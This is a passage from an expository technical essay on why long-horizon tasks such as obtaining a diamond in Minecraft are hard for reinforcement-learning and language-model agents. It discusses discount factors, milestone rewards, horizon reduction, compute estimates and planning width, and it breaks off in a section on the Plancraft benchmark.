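4. The action model trains on what actually happened, learning that these actions produced this change in the picture.

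A failed attempt is still a correct example of what the controls do. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent ended up. If the agent is standing in front of a tree and hasn't learned to break it, the planner keeps showing the tree breaking until a random variation works. The action model learns from that success, so the agent can get past the same obstacle more easily next time.

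Suppose a task contains ten unfamiliar moves and a random attempt at each succeeds one time in 100. An agent that has to get all ten right in a row will succeed, on average, once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a planner can keep the agent at each obstacle until it gets past, and the agent remembers what worked, random play has to find only one move at a time, which takes about 1,000 attempts in total.

The random variation also has to suit the game. Ryu and colleagues make it change slowly, because players usually hold an action for many ticks and rapid variation would interrupt the action. This works somewhat like the action repeat in the log example, but without fixing how long each action lasts.

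One comparison shows how little a model learns about breaking blocks from random play. It paired the same video planner with two action models, one trained on random walks and the other with Mirror, and gave each pairing ten attempts at each of several simple instructions. In a woodland world, the model trained on random walks climbed a hill in all ten attempts and swam in seven, but it never chopped down a tree or dug into the ground. Mirror's model chopped down a tree in all ten attempts and dug in nine. Random play includes plenty of walking, but the attack key is rarely held long enough to show what it does.

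In the diamond task, Mirror trained for 10 million steps, or about 140 hours of game time, with ordinary controls and normal block-breaking speed. It then made a stone pickaxe in 73% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 16%. Ryu and colleagues also scored it under DreamerV3's stricter rules, which end an episode after 30 minutes or at the first death. Under these rules, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3 after the same amount of training, even though DreamerV3 had rewards, crafting commands and faster block breaking. DreamerV3 obtained cobblestone more often, in 67% of episodes compared with 57% for Mirror.

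The same comparison includes PPO, which used DreamerV3's easier controls and gathered a log in 75% of episodes after 10 million steps. VPT's untrained agent never did this reliably in a training setup that ran for about 14 billion steps. The experiments differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to faster block breaking. Still, PPO also started without human data, and it gathered logs easily once breaking a block no longer took 60 uninterrupted ticks of attacking.

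Mirror trained its action model without rewards or recorded human actions, but it had other help. A hand-written program read the agent's inventory and selected the next item for the video planner to pursue. Some training episodes also began from saved worlds in which the agent already had a stone pickaxe, so it didn't have to repeat the early steps every time. The biggest source of help was the human footage, which let the agent search near a path that people had already found. Mirror shows that an agent can avoid most of the work of random exploration by starting with a great deal of knowledge about what success looks like.

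Mirror's self-taught agent never obtained a diamond. Ryu and colleagues attributed this largely to the video planner, which had little footage of the later stages and worked poorly when the agent got into situations that human players rarely face. Only 9.5 hours of the footage showed people working towards a diamond. To test this explanation, they replaced the planner with a trained VPT agent that played ahead in a copy of the game, and gave only the resulting images to a new action model. This model, which also started without knowledge of the controls, obtained diamonds after about 80 hours of play.

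## How far ahead the training signal reaches

After an agent finds a reward, training has to credit the earlier actions that helped. The discount factor, γ, limits how far back that credit can reach. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value, which can be tiny over thousands of steps even when γ is very close to 1.

### The weight of a diamond 20 minutes away

Both DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 use γ = 0.997, so their discount horizon is about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. A reward at that distance still counts for 37% of its face value, but the weight keeps halving every 231 steps. For a diamond 24,000 steps away, it is

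0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³².

This number is so small that a computer adding it to a reward of 1 gets 1 after rounding. Baker and colleagues chose a higher discount factor, 0.999, for VPT's reinforcement learning.

| Agent | γ | Discount horizon | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | Weight of a reward 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 0.999 | 1,000 steps (50 seconds) | 0.30 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | 0.997 | 333 steps (17 seconds) | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻³² |

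Raising γ from 0.997 to 0.999 triples the discount horizon and makes a reward one minute away count for 11 times as much. The diamond is still too far away for its reward to count for much at the start of an episode. VPT's training episodes lasted only 12,000 steps, yet a reward at the very end had a weight of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ at the start. For a reward 20 minutes away to keep 37% of its value at 20 steps a second, γ would have to be about 0.99996.

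How many seconds ahead a discount factor γ reaches depends on the length of a step. If each step lasts k times as long, γᵏ gives the same reach in seconds. To match DreamerV3's 17 seconds, an agent that chooses an action five times a second needs 0.997⁴, or about 0.988, and one that chooses 60 times a second needs the cube root of 0.997, or about 0.999. VPT also uses 0.999, but it takes 20 steps a second, so it reaches three times as far.

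Researchers don't always make this adjustment. Hafner and colleagues used a γ of 0.997 for every game they tested DreamerV3 on, including Atari games in which each action lasts four frames. At 60 frames a second, that gives a discount horizon of about 22 seconds. Adding the same action repeat to DreamerV3 in Minecraft without changing γ would lengthen its discount horizon from 17 to 67 seconds, with no change to the game or the learning algorithm.

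### Rewards along the way

All three agents avoided the problem by training on rewards that come well before the diamond. For VPT, Baker and colleagues worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe, listed the items a player would need to make it, and assigned a reward to each. Wooden and stone items have a base reward of 1, items that need coal 2, items that need iron 4, and diamonds and the diamond pickaxe 8. When a player needs several of the same item, the reward is divided among them. For example, each of the first 20 planks earns 1/20, so that the agent doesn't pile up planks instead of making a crafting table. An agent that collects everything on the list and makes one diamond pickaxe earns 40 points, 24 of them before the first diamond.

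DreamerV3's rewards are simpler. Besides the +1 for each new item, the only rewards are a penalty of 0.01 for each heart of health the agent loses and a gain of 0.01 for each heart it regains. The penalty matters more than its size suggests because future rewards are discounted. A new item 77 seconds away is worth 0.01 to the agent now, the same as one heart.

Dreamer 4 has a separate reward for each of 20 tasks. Besides the twelve items, these include mining coal, placing a crafting table, opening a furnace and using a pickaxe. The agent receives the name of one task as an input, and the rewards and values it learns are for that task. During the log-collecting step of the researchers' fixed sequence of tasks, only logs count. The diamond therefore has zero weight in those early choices, rather than 5 × 10⁻³².

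Much of Dreamer 4's learning also took place within seconds of a success. Its longest training sequences were 256 frames, or about 13 seconds, and Hafner and colleagues made sure that half of the sequences showed a player accomplishing one of the tasks.

A language model, instead of a researcher, can supply the milestones. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a description of the agent's situation and asked for goals. The agent earned extra reward whenever events in its imagined sequences matched a goal closely enough. The reward shrank as a goal became familiar, so that the agent would not keep repeating easy ones. In Minecraft, the agent performed 9.9% better than DreamerV3.

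### The gaps between items

Even when a task has milestones, the next milestone is often further away than the agent's discount horizon. Hafner and colleagues recorded how long Dreamer 4 took to get each item, and subtracting each time from the next gives a rough estimate of the gaps between milestones.

| Item | Average time (minutes) | Gap since previous item (minutes) | Weight of a reward at the end of the gap |
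|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Planks | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Stick | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Crafting table | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Cobblestone | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Stone pickaxe | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Iron ore | 9.9 | 3.2 | 0.00001 |
| Furnace | 11.0 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Iron ingot | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.006 |
| Iron pickaxe | 13.3 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Diamond | 20.7 | 7.4 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

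These gaps are only estimates, because each average covers a different set of episodes. Of 1,000 attempts, 991 produced a log, 290 an iron pickaxe and 7 a diamond. The seven that reached a diamond had probably been quick to make the pickaxe, in which case their last stretch took longer than 7.4 minutes. The same problem distorts the averages for an earlier version of the agent, before its reinforcement learning. That version took 17.2 minutes on average to get an iron ingot but only 17.0 to make an iron pickaxe, which requires three ingots. The slower episodes got an ingot but never made the pickaxe, so they count only in the first average. The gaps between rewards are also shorter than the gaps between items, because some of the 20 tasks, such as placing the crafting table, come between items.

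The weights in the table also assume that every reward arrives exactly on schedule, but finding a diamond depends on luck, and discounting gives early finds much more weight. If diamonds turn up at random while the agent digs, at a constant rate, with an average wait of 7.4 minutes, the expected weight is 1/(1 + 26.7), or about 0.04, instead of 3 × 10⁻¹². Nearly all of that weight comes from the few searches that find a diamond almost at once. So an agent that already has an iron pickaxe can learn from its rewards to dig in better places, even though a typical search lasts far beyond its discount horizon.

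Even if all twelve waits vary at random in this way, the diamond has almost no influence on the first choices. Its expected weight at the start of the game is the product of twelve such fractions, about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one part in a billion. The assumption of random waits is also generous, because nobody can get a crafting table instantly.

An agent can therefore reach a diamond even though the diamond had almost no weight in its early choices. It learns to chop trees because logs earn a reward. Once it has logs, the reward for planks is close enough to affect its choices, and after that the reward for the crafting table. Earning each reward puts the agent in a position to earn the next, and the sequence of rewarded items leads to the diamond.

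Human recordings also helped VPT and Dreamer 4. Players in those recordings gathered wood partly because they wanted iron and diamonds later, and a network that copies them copies the preparation too. Training then penalised both agents for straying far from the copied behaviour. An agent can inherit useful habits this way even if its own rewards never make them worthwhile. DreamerV3 had no recordings to copy, so it depended more on the milestone rewards.

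### How a value function passes credit back

DreamerV3's imagined sequences are only 15 steps long, and hardly any of them contain a new item. To learn from the rest, the agent uses a value function, a network that estimates the total discounted reward to expect from a given situation. When an imagined sequence ends, the estimate stands in for everything that would have followed:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₄ + γ¹⁵V(s₁₅).

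Here s₁₅ is the situation after 15 steps and V(s₁₅) is its estimated value. Training moves the estimate for the starting situation towards this total. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the network learns partly from its own estimates.

Bootstrapping passes credit backwards in stages. At first, only situations within 15 steps of a log gain value, because sequences that start there can end in a reward. Sequences that reach one of those situations are then valued too, so situations up to 30 steps away also gain value. Credit would have to pass through at least 72 such stages to cover the 1,080 steps that Dreamer 4 needed on average for its first log. In practice the stages overlap, and a network that has learned the value of standing in front of one tree can apply it to other trees.

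VPT trained on real episodes instead of imagined ones, but it also relied on a value function. A setting called λ controls how much weight training gives to the rewards the agent actually received rather than to its value estimates. It is 0.95 for all of DreamerV3's training and for VPT's. With γ = 0.999, the direct influence of later events then shrinks by about 5% per step. After three seconds it is down to 4%, and beyond that the training signal comes almost entirely from value estimates.

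The value function accounts for rewards beyond the end of a sequence, but it still discounts them. If the next reward is certain to arrive in 3,840 steps, which is Dreamer 4's average gap before iron ore, a perfect estimate at γ = 0.997 is 0.00001. For a route half a minute quicker, it is 0.00006, so the network's estimates would have to be precise enough to distinguish these two values.

Dreamer 4 partly remedies this by training its policy only on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. A tiny advantage therefore counts as much as a large one, provided the network estimates its sign correctly. For very distant rewards it usually can't, because ordinary estimation errors are far larger than the advantage.

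### When the nearest reward points the wrong way

Pursuing the nearest reward usually works in Minecraft because most items are needed for the next one. Baker and colleagues found an exception they call "deceptive". After making a wooden pickaxe, an agent gets cobblestone fastest by digging straight down. But this leaves its crafting table on the surface, and it needs one to make the stone pickaxe. It would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the table before digging.

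Whether that is worth it to the agent depends on γ. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for the first cobblestone and 1 point for the stone pickaxe, at the following illustrative times.

| Plan | Cobblestone after | Stone pickaxe after | Total value if γ = 0.999 | Total value if γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig at once | 5 seconds | 120 seconds | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Pick up the table first | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.12 | 0.58 |

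The agent should pick up the table under VPT's discount factor but dig at once under DreamerV3's, even though digging at once doubles the time it takes to make the stone pickaxe. A better learning algorithm wouldn't change this, because digging at once yields a higher return under those rewards and that discount factor. This example tests foresight better than most of the diamond task does, with a delay of one minute rather than twenty.

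Baker and colleagues were concerned that an agent would first learn the quick way to get cobblestone and then have to unlearn it, because it can't learn the value of a stone pickaxe until it has made one. A higher discount factor can't help until the agent has found the later reward.

### Does removing the discount solve the problem?

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) shows why removing discounting, by setting γ to 1, isn't enough to let agents learn from distant rewards. The researchers tested whether standard methods could solve hard tasks with enough data, using reinforcement learning from fixed recordings, the setting in which Dreamer 4 also learned. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm moves eight cubes or solves a puzzle by pressing buttons, and a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. To make the conditions as easy as they could, they gave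 the agents exact descriptions of the situation instead of pictures, and up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Park and colleagues added more data, but results often stopped improving well short of full success. Using networks up to 35 times as large helped somewhat on some tasks but did not solve them. The same methods could solve versions with fewer cubes or buttons, so the recordings seemed good enough to learn from.

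Park and colleagues blame the horizon and distinguish two kinds. The value horizon is the number of times a method has to pass value estimates backwards to connect a situation with the goal. The policy horizon concerns the choice of actions. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which action suits each pair of current situation and goal, and this gets more complicated as the goal gets further away. For instance, the right first step towards a distant part of a maze depends on the layout of everything in between.

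An artificial task called a combination lock isolates the value horizon. The agent moves along a row of positions. At each position, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end. The correct actions are random, so the agent has to memorise them all.

This resembles the first game in the previous section, where finding the full sequence by chance was nearly impossible, but here the agent doesn't have to explore because the recordings cover every position and both actions. Park and colleagues also set γ to 1, so the goal keeps its full weight at any distance. The remaining problem is passing the goal's value back along the row.

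Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN, one that looked a single step ahead before relying on its own estimate and one that looked 64 steps ahead. In a lock with 4,096 positions, credit has to pass through 4,096 estimates in the first version and 64 in the second. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 positions, the one-step version's performance fell much sooner.

Accumulated error may explain this result. Both versions matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and they got worse with distance from the goal. Each estimate includes the error in the next one and adds a small error of its own. If every stage adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total is about 41 points after 4,096 stages and 0.64 after 64. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

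This also explains why researchers keep discounting. With γ below 1, an inherited error shrinks at each stage, and the total can't exceed the error per stage divided by 1 − γ. For an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.997, that is about 3.3, however long the task. DreamerV3's discount gives the diamond almost no weight in its first choices, but it also limits how much mistakes made thousands of steps away can distort its value estimates.

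### Shortening the horizon

Park and colleagues then shortened each horizon in the robot tasks. To shorten the value horizon, they used n-step returns, which add n recorded rewards to an estimate of the rest, as in the 64-step version of DQN. This greatly improved results on many of the tasks without a larger network. To shorten the policy horizon, they split the policy in two. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. This helped on a different set of tasks, some of which, including the eight-cube task, could not be solved without it.

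Their own method, SHARSA, does both. Its high-level policy proposes several subgoals like those in the recordings, a value function picks the best, and a low-level policy acts to reach it. SHARSA was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master all of them.

The Minecraft agents use hand-designed versions of both remedies. Milestone rewards shorten the value horizon, because credit for an iron pickaxe only has to travel back to the previous item. Dreamer 4's separate tasks also shorten the policy horizon, since "mine a log" is easier to turn into key presses than "get a diamond". People chose the items in advance for all three agents, whereas a SHARSA agent picks its own subgoals. Park and colleagues didn't test Minecraft, so we can't tell how much each change contributed there.

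Shorter horizons can also remove information that the agent needs. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for methods that learn only from segments of a fixed length H. In their first example, an agent chooses left or right and then walks down a corridor with no further choices. At the end it gets a point if it chose left and nothing if it chose right. The learner sees only segments that start after the choice and stop before the end. These segments look the same whichever way the agent chose, so no amount of data can show that left is better. Their third example is similar, with two corridors that look the same in the agent's description of the world.

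In Nidadala and Guthi's second example, a greedy action earns one point at every step, but using it even once leads to a large penalty after the last step. An agent that adds up rewards over a short segment never counts the penalty, so it always chooses the greedy action, no matter how large the penalty is.

A problem is H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. In such a problem, two policies that produce the same segments must earn the same total reward. This condition is hard to check in a real task because it requires knowing what happens outside the segments.

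The proofs are correct but cover less than the title suggests. In two of the three examples, the segments leave out the action the agent is supposed to learn, so the failure isn't surprising. The argument also doesn't apply to every way of shortening the horizon. Park and colleagues' n-step returns end with a value estimate, which can pass information about a later penalty from one segment to another, as long as the agent can see in each situation whether it has already been greedy. Nidadala and Guthi present their result as complementing Park and colleagues' findings, not refuting them.

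Even without segments, discounting produces a milder version of the greedy example. At γ = 0.997, an agent prefers gaining one point now to avoiding a loss of 1,000 points if the loss is more than about 1.9 minutes away. The diamond task seldom presents this trade-off. Taking the nearest item is nearly always right, so the task nearly meets the condition that short horizons require. An agent could do well at it and still fail badly at a task of the same length in which early gains lead to later losses.

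### What a longer horizon costs

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses another measure of horizon to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This measure, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much experience a model must process to get one useful piece of feedback on whether a change has made it better or worse. Despite the name, it is unrelated to Laidlaw and colleagues' exponent, so "Cotra's horizon length" is a safer label.

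Her formula is

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ.

F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, and H here is Cotra's horizon length in seconds. P is the number of parameters in the network, and KPᵅ estimates how many pieces of feedback a network of that size needs. Doubling H doubles the total computation needed for training.

Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for the horizon, H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on H, her central estimate for models based on existing neural networks ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check, which found that she had underestimated how fast the effective computing power available for training would grow.

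Cotra's horizon length can be much shorter than the task. In her example, a model answers customer service calls that last a few minutes, but much of what it has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it can get feedback on that after every word or so. Many replies also depend only on what the customer has just said. She expects longer horizons elsewhere because some important human abilities may have evolved through feedback that took years, such as whether a person survived and had children.

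How often an agent gets feedback on the diamond task depends on the training method. During behavioural cloning, VPT got feedback on its prediction for every frame, or 20 times a second. During reinforcement learning with milestones, feedback comes every minute or two. If only the diamond were rewarded, feedback would come about once every 20 minutes. On a simple reading of Cotra's formula, learning from the diamond alone would take about 12 times as much compute as learning from twelve evenly spaced items, and about 24,000 times as much as learning from every frame. But the formula leaves out exploration, and an untrained agent rewarded only for the diamond would almost certainly never receive any feedback.

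Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether a longer horizon really acts as a simple multiplier. They trained agents to label pictures of handwritten digits, with one point for each correct answer. Every picture is independent of the last, so the natural horizon is a single step. They lengthened it artificially by giving each answer credit for later rewards as well, using

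γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

for horizons h between 1 and 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own result. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and most of the credit comes from answers to other pictures, which is pure noise.

If the agent's accuracy stays the same, the variance of the credit is (h + 1)²/(4h) times what it was at h = 1, so it grows roughly in proportion to h. At h = 256 the variance is about 65 times as large, and averaging it out takes about 65 times as many examples.

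The best network size for a given amount of computation grows as a power of that amount. Hilton and colleagues found that changing h mostly changed the multiplier in this relationship and left the exponent about the same. This fits Cotra's formula, where H multiplies the computation needed for training but doesn't affect how it grows with network size. Hilton and colleagues also suspect that longer horizons explain why the best networks for games are smaller, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, than those for predicting text or images with the same computation.

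The digit task is a very mild long-horizon task, since no answer affects any later picture. Its values of h are also lower than those of the Minecraft agents, whose discount factors correspond by the same formula to h = 666 for DreamerV3 and h = 1,999 for VPT.

Hilton and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Park and colleagues, who found that more data often stopped helping. The difference probably comes from how the agents assigned credit. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues set λ to 1, so credit came from rewards the agent had received. Those rewards are noisy, but more data averages the noise out. The methods that struggled with Park and colleagues' combination lock learned from their own estimates, whose errors build up in one direction and aren't removed by more of the same data. With λ at 0.95, VPT and DreamerV3 also learn mostly from their own estimates once a reward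 is more than a second or so away. A reward at the end of a 20-minute task would probably be harder for them to learn from than Cotra's multiplier implies.

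## Counting subgoals and measuring the lookahead they require

Counting the milestones used in training is another way to measure the task. In the Dreamer papers, Hafner and colleagues count 12 items on the way to the diamond. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of subgoals at 13 or more. In that paper's agent, DEPS, a language model writes a plan as a list of subgoals, and a separate controller network carries out each one with low-level actions.

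The two counts are closer than they seem. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list how many skills each task needs, counting repeated steps of the same kind only once. They list 12 for the diamond, and their numbers for earlier items also match the Dreamer ladder: five for the wooden pickaxe, seven for the stone pickaxe and 11 for the iron pickaxe. A 13th step could be getting coal for the furnace, making a second trip for wood, or equipping the iron pickaxe, which DEPS treats as a separate skill.

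### Actions that last many ticks

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave reinforcement learning a formal way to treat something like "mine a log" as a single action, which they called an option. An option consists of the situations in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. For "mine a log", the agent might start whenever it can see a tree, follow a policy for walking and chopping, and stop when it holds a log.

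An option that lasts k ticks is valued like DreamerV3's 15-step imagined sequences, by adding the discounted rewards along the way to γᵏ times the value of the situation in which it stops. The agent makes one decision instead of k, but the discount still applies at every tick. With γ = 0.997, a diamond twelve options and 24,000 ticks away has a weight of 5 × 10⁻³². If the discount applied once per option instead, the weight would be 0.997¹², or about 0.96.

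By definition, an option can have any length. A single tick of attacking is an option, and so is "get a diamond". The same run can therefore count as 24,000 options, twelve, or one, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one count.

### Which item needs which

The requirements between items are a firmer basis for measurement, because the game fixes them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, represent them as a graph. An arrow runs from one item to another if the player needs the first to obtain the second. The arrows never form a loop, since no item requires itself, even indirectly. For the diamond, the graph looks like this:

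| Item | Directly requires | Items in the longest chain up to here |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | 1 |
| Planks | Log | 2 |
| Stick | Planks | 3 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 3 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, stick, crafting table | 4 |
| Cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe | 5 |
| Stone pickaxe | Cobblestone, stick, crafting table | 6 |
| Furnace | Cobblestone, crafting table | 6 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 7 |
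| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace | 8 |
| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingot, stick, crafting table | 9 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 10 |

The longest chain has ten items: log, planks, stick, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond. The crafting table and the furnace are side branches.

Twelve items have 479,001,600 possible orders, and only six of them satisfy every requirement. The order is fixed except for two choices. The player can make the stick and the crafting table in either order, which gives two possibilities. The furnace can come before the stone pickaxe, between the stone pickaxe and the iron ore, or after the iron ore, which gives three.

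A player who knows the requirements can work out the order backwards. A diamond needs an iron pickaxe, an iron pickaxe needs ingots, ingots need ore and a furnace, and so on down to the log. Apart from lucky finds, there is only one way to get each item, so the player never has to compare alternatives. Other Minecraft tasks offer a choice. In Wang and colleagues' example, a player who needs a bed can take one from a village or make one with wool, which comes from sheep or from spiders' string. The best choice depends on what is nearby.

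### How far ahead the player has to think

The number of subgoals (12) and the length of the longest chain (10) are properties of the graph. Planning depth is a separate measure, the number of future choices an agent must consider together.

Suppose a player has to pick 12 flowers and knows where they all are. This task also has 12 subgoals, but its longest chain is only one subgoal long, because no flower requires another. If any route will do, the player can keep walking to the nearest flower without planning past it. If the player needs the shortest route, the best first flower may depend on the positions of all the others, and the planning depth can be as high as 12.

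A player can complete the diamond ladder by repeatedly getting any item on the list that they lack and already have the means to get. There are never more than two such items, and either is a safe choice, so the planning depth is one at the level of the recipe. A longer chain, such as the one that leads to the Ender Dragon, adds subgoals but does not necessarily require the player to look further ahead.

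Quantities complicate this slightly, because a player who goes underground with too little wood has to come back up. The wooden pickaxe takes nine planks: four for the crafting table, two for a batch of sticks and three for the pickaxe itself. The player needs three logs, which make twelve planks. The leftover sticks go into the stone pickaxe, and two of the three leftover planks make sticks for the iron one. A player who collected just enough logs for the wooden pickaxe and took the crafting table along would run short only of fuel for the furnace.

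The short-sighted rule is safe only if mistakes are reversible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, so they have to think ahead before each push. Planning researchers call such a situation a dead end. The diamond task has several candidates:

- **Spent materials.** A player can waste iron on a bucket or planks on a door. They then have to collect more, but the world contains far more than anyone needs.
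- **Lost or worn-out tools.** A player without tools can still break a tree by hand, and the whole ladder can be climbed again from there.
- **Lava.** It destroys items and usually kills the player, but there are other diamonds.
- **Death.** The player has to start again from the log. Only for DreamerV3, whose episodes ended at death, was it a real dead end.

A time limit can also turn a setback into a dead end. Under Dreamer 4's one-hour limit, an agent that loses everything after ten minutes has a fair chance to recover, but after 50 minutes it almost certainly can't. Avoiding such losses means staying clear of lava and monsters at each moment, which takes seconds of foresight. No crafting choice makes the diamond permanently unobtainable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that dead ends may be uncommon in the environments they used, so their work may overlook this part of planning.

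### A measure of search that ignores plan length

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced width, a measure of how much search a problem needs. It applies to classical planning, where a program knows all the rules and each action's result is certain. The program describes each situation by a list of facts, such as "the player has a stick", that are either true or false. With 100 facts there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ situations, or about 10³⁰, far too many to search.

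Their search procedure, IW(k), explores situations in order of their distance from the start. It discards each new situation unless some combination of at most k facts is true there for the first time in the search. With N facts, it keeps at most roughly Nᵏ situations, or about 10,000 for 100 facts and k = 2.

A problem's width is the smallest k for which a sequence of combinations of at most k facts leads from the start to the goal. In this sequence, every shortest plan for one combination must become a shortest plan for the next when some single action is added. If the width is k, IW(k) finds a shortest solution.

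Bonet and Geffner (2023) work through examples with towers of blocks in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*. To clear a block with ten others on top of it, a robot arm lifts each one and puts it on the table, which takes 19 actions. With 1,000 blocks on top, it takes 1,999. The width is 1 in both cases because the search only has to track one fact at a time, such as "the arm is holding block seven". To put one block on top of another from a different tower, the search also has to track that the first block is clear while the arm uncovers the second, so the width is 2. If the goal specifies the positions of many blocks at once, the width has no upper limit.

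Small widths are common when the goal is a single fact. Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard planning problems into 37,921 problems with one goal each. For each one, they recorded the smallest k at which IW(k) found a plan. This k can't be higher than the true width. Averaged over problem types, k was 1 for 37% of the problems and 2 for 51%. Their procedure solved 34,627 of the problems, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning by language models.

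If we treat the twelve items on the diamond ladder as facts and ignore quantities and the using up of materials, IW(1) fails early. After the player makes planks, it generates one state with a stick and another with a crafting table. Neither item is new in the state that has both, so IW(1) discards that state and never reaches the wooden pickaxe. IW(2) keeps it because the pair is new. The same happens with the furnace and the iron ore, and nothing on the ladder requires tracking more than a pair, so the width is 2. If the game added 1,000 more items after the diamond, each requiring the one before, the plan would be 1,000 steps longer but the width would still be 2. A version with quantities might have a somewhat higher width, since the wooden pickaxe requires planks, sticks and a table together.

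Width, like Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, is an exponent, so a small increase makes a problem much harder. But width measures search by a program that already knows the rules, while the effective horizon measures trial and error by an agent that doesn't. Width also leaves out everything a Minecraft player can't see, including where the diamonds are.

### Where language models go wrong

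An agent can fail at the recipe because it doesn't know the requirements, puts the steps together badly, or can't carry them out. Several experiments help separate these causes.

Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on the task of obtaining a diamond, with three ways of carrying out the plan. It succeeded in 0.59% of ten-minute attempts with one learned controller and in 1.84% with another, which ran in a different version of the game. The third way was a text-only world that keeps the crafting recipes and mining rules but needs no controller, and DEPS succeeded there 50% of the time.

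Execution therefore accounts for most of the failures. The first controller's record on separate skills points the same way:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mine one log (oak) | 39% |
| Mine one cobblestone | 95% |
| Mine three iron ore | 16% |
| Smelt an item | 80% |
| Craft an item at a crafting table | 90% |
| Mine a diamond with an iron pickaxe | 35% |

The plan includes four items that need a crafting table: the three pickaxes and the furnace. Multiplying the rates gives

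0.39 × 0.95 × 0.16 × 0.80 × 0.90⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 1.1%.

If the plan is correct half the time, the expected success rate is about 0.5%, close to the 0.59% that DEPS achieved. The match is partly luck, because the estimate leaves out differences that push the rate in opposite directions. DEPS could retry failed steps, which helped it, but it also needed more than one log and had less time for each skill than in the separate tests.

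A 50% success rate in the text world is still poor for a well-known twelve-step recipe. The number of steps doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the same world, DEPS succeeded on 70% of a group of iron-crafting tasks that need 11 to 14 skills, but on only 56% of another group, digging tasks that need 7 to 10.

DEPS depended heavily on correcting its plans. When a subgoal failed, a program produced a text description of the situation, and the language model generated an explanation of the failure and a new plan. On the simplest group of tasks, this raised the success rate from 29% to 80%. Such corrections work well in Minecraft because a wrong plan usually wastes only time. In Sokoban, they would often come too late because a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

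Lee and colleagues asked a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to predict the dependency graph. It left out real requirements and included items that don't exist in the game. Feedback about its failures didn't help much, because it often repeated the same errors. An agent that relied on such self-correction had the right requirements for about 40% of 67 items, the same as an agent that never corrected anything.

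Their own agent, XENON, makes corrections without the language model. It counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded or failed for each item. If all three keep failing for an item, it treats its list of requirements as wrong and uses those of similar items it has already obtained. XENON learned the correct requirements for about 60% of the items with a weak controller, 90% with a better one and 97% with a perfect one.

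| XENON's success rate | Given the true graph | With the graph it learned |
|---|---|---|
| All 67 goals | 79% | 54% |
| Diamond group | 75% | 64% |
| Redstone group (devices such as compasses and pistons) | 75% | 0% |

The redstone results show how much depends on knowing the requirements. The diamond results are less informative about learning, because Lee and colleagues gave XENON a human-written plan for mining a diamond at the start. Once XENON has a graph, it finds the order by following the arrows backwards from the goal, so little planning remains. But a correct graph doesn't guarantee success. When the researchers gave the true graph to an older agent, Optimus-1, running the same small model, it scored only 10% on the diamond group. Its language model had to write long plans from long instructions, and it sometimes chose wrong actions or left out items listed in the instructions.

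### Crafting against a planner

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) removes the landscape and keeps only the crafting window. The agent starts with a set of items, some of them useless for the task, and has to craft a target item within 30 steps. It moves items between numbered slots and arranges the ingredients in the right pattern, or smelts them.

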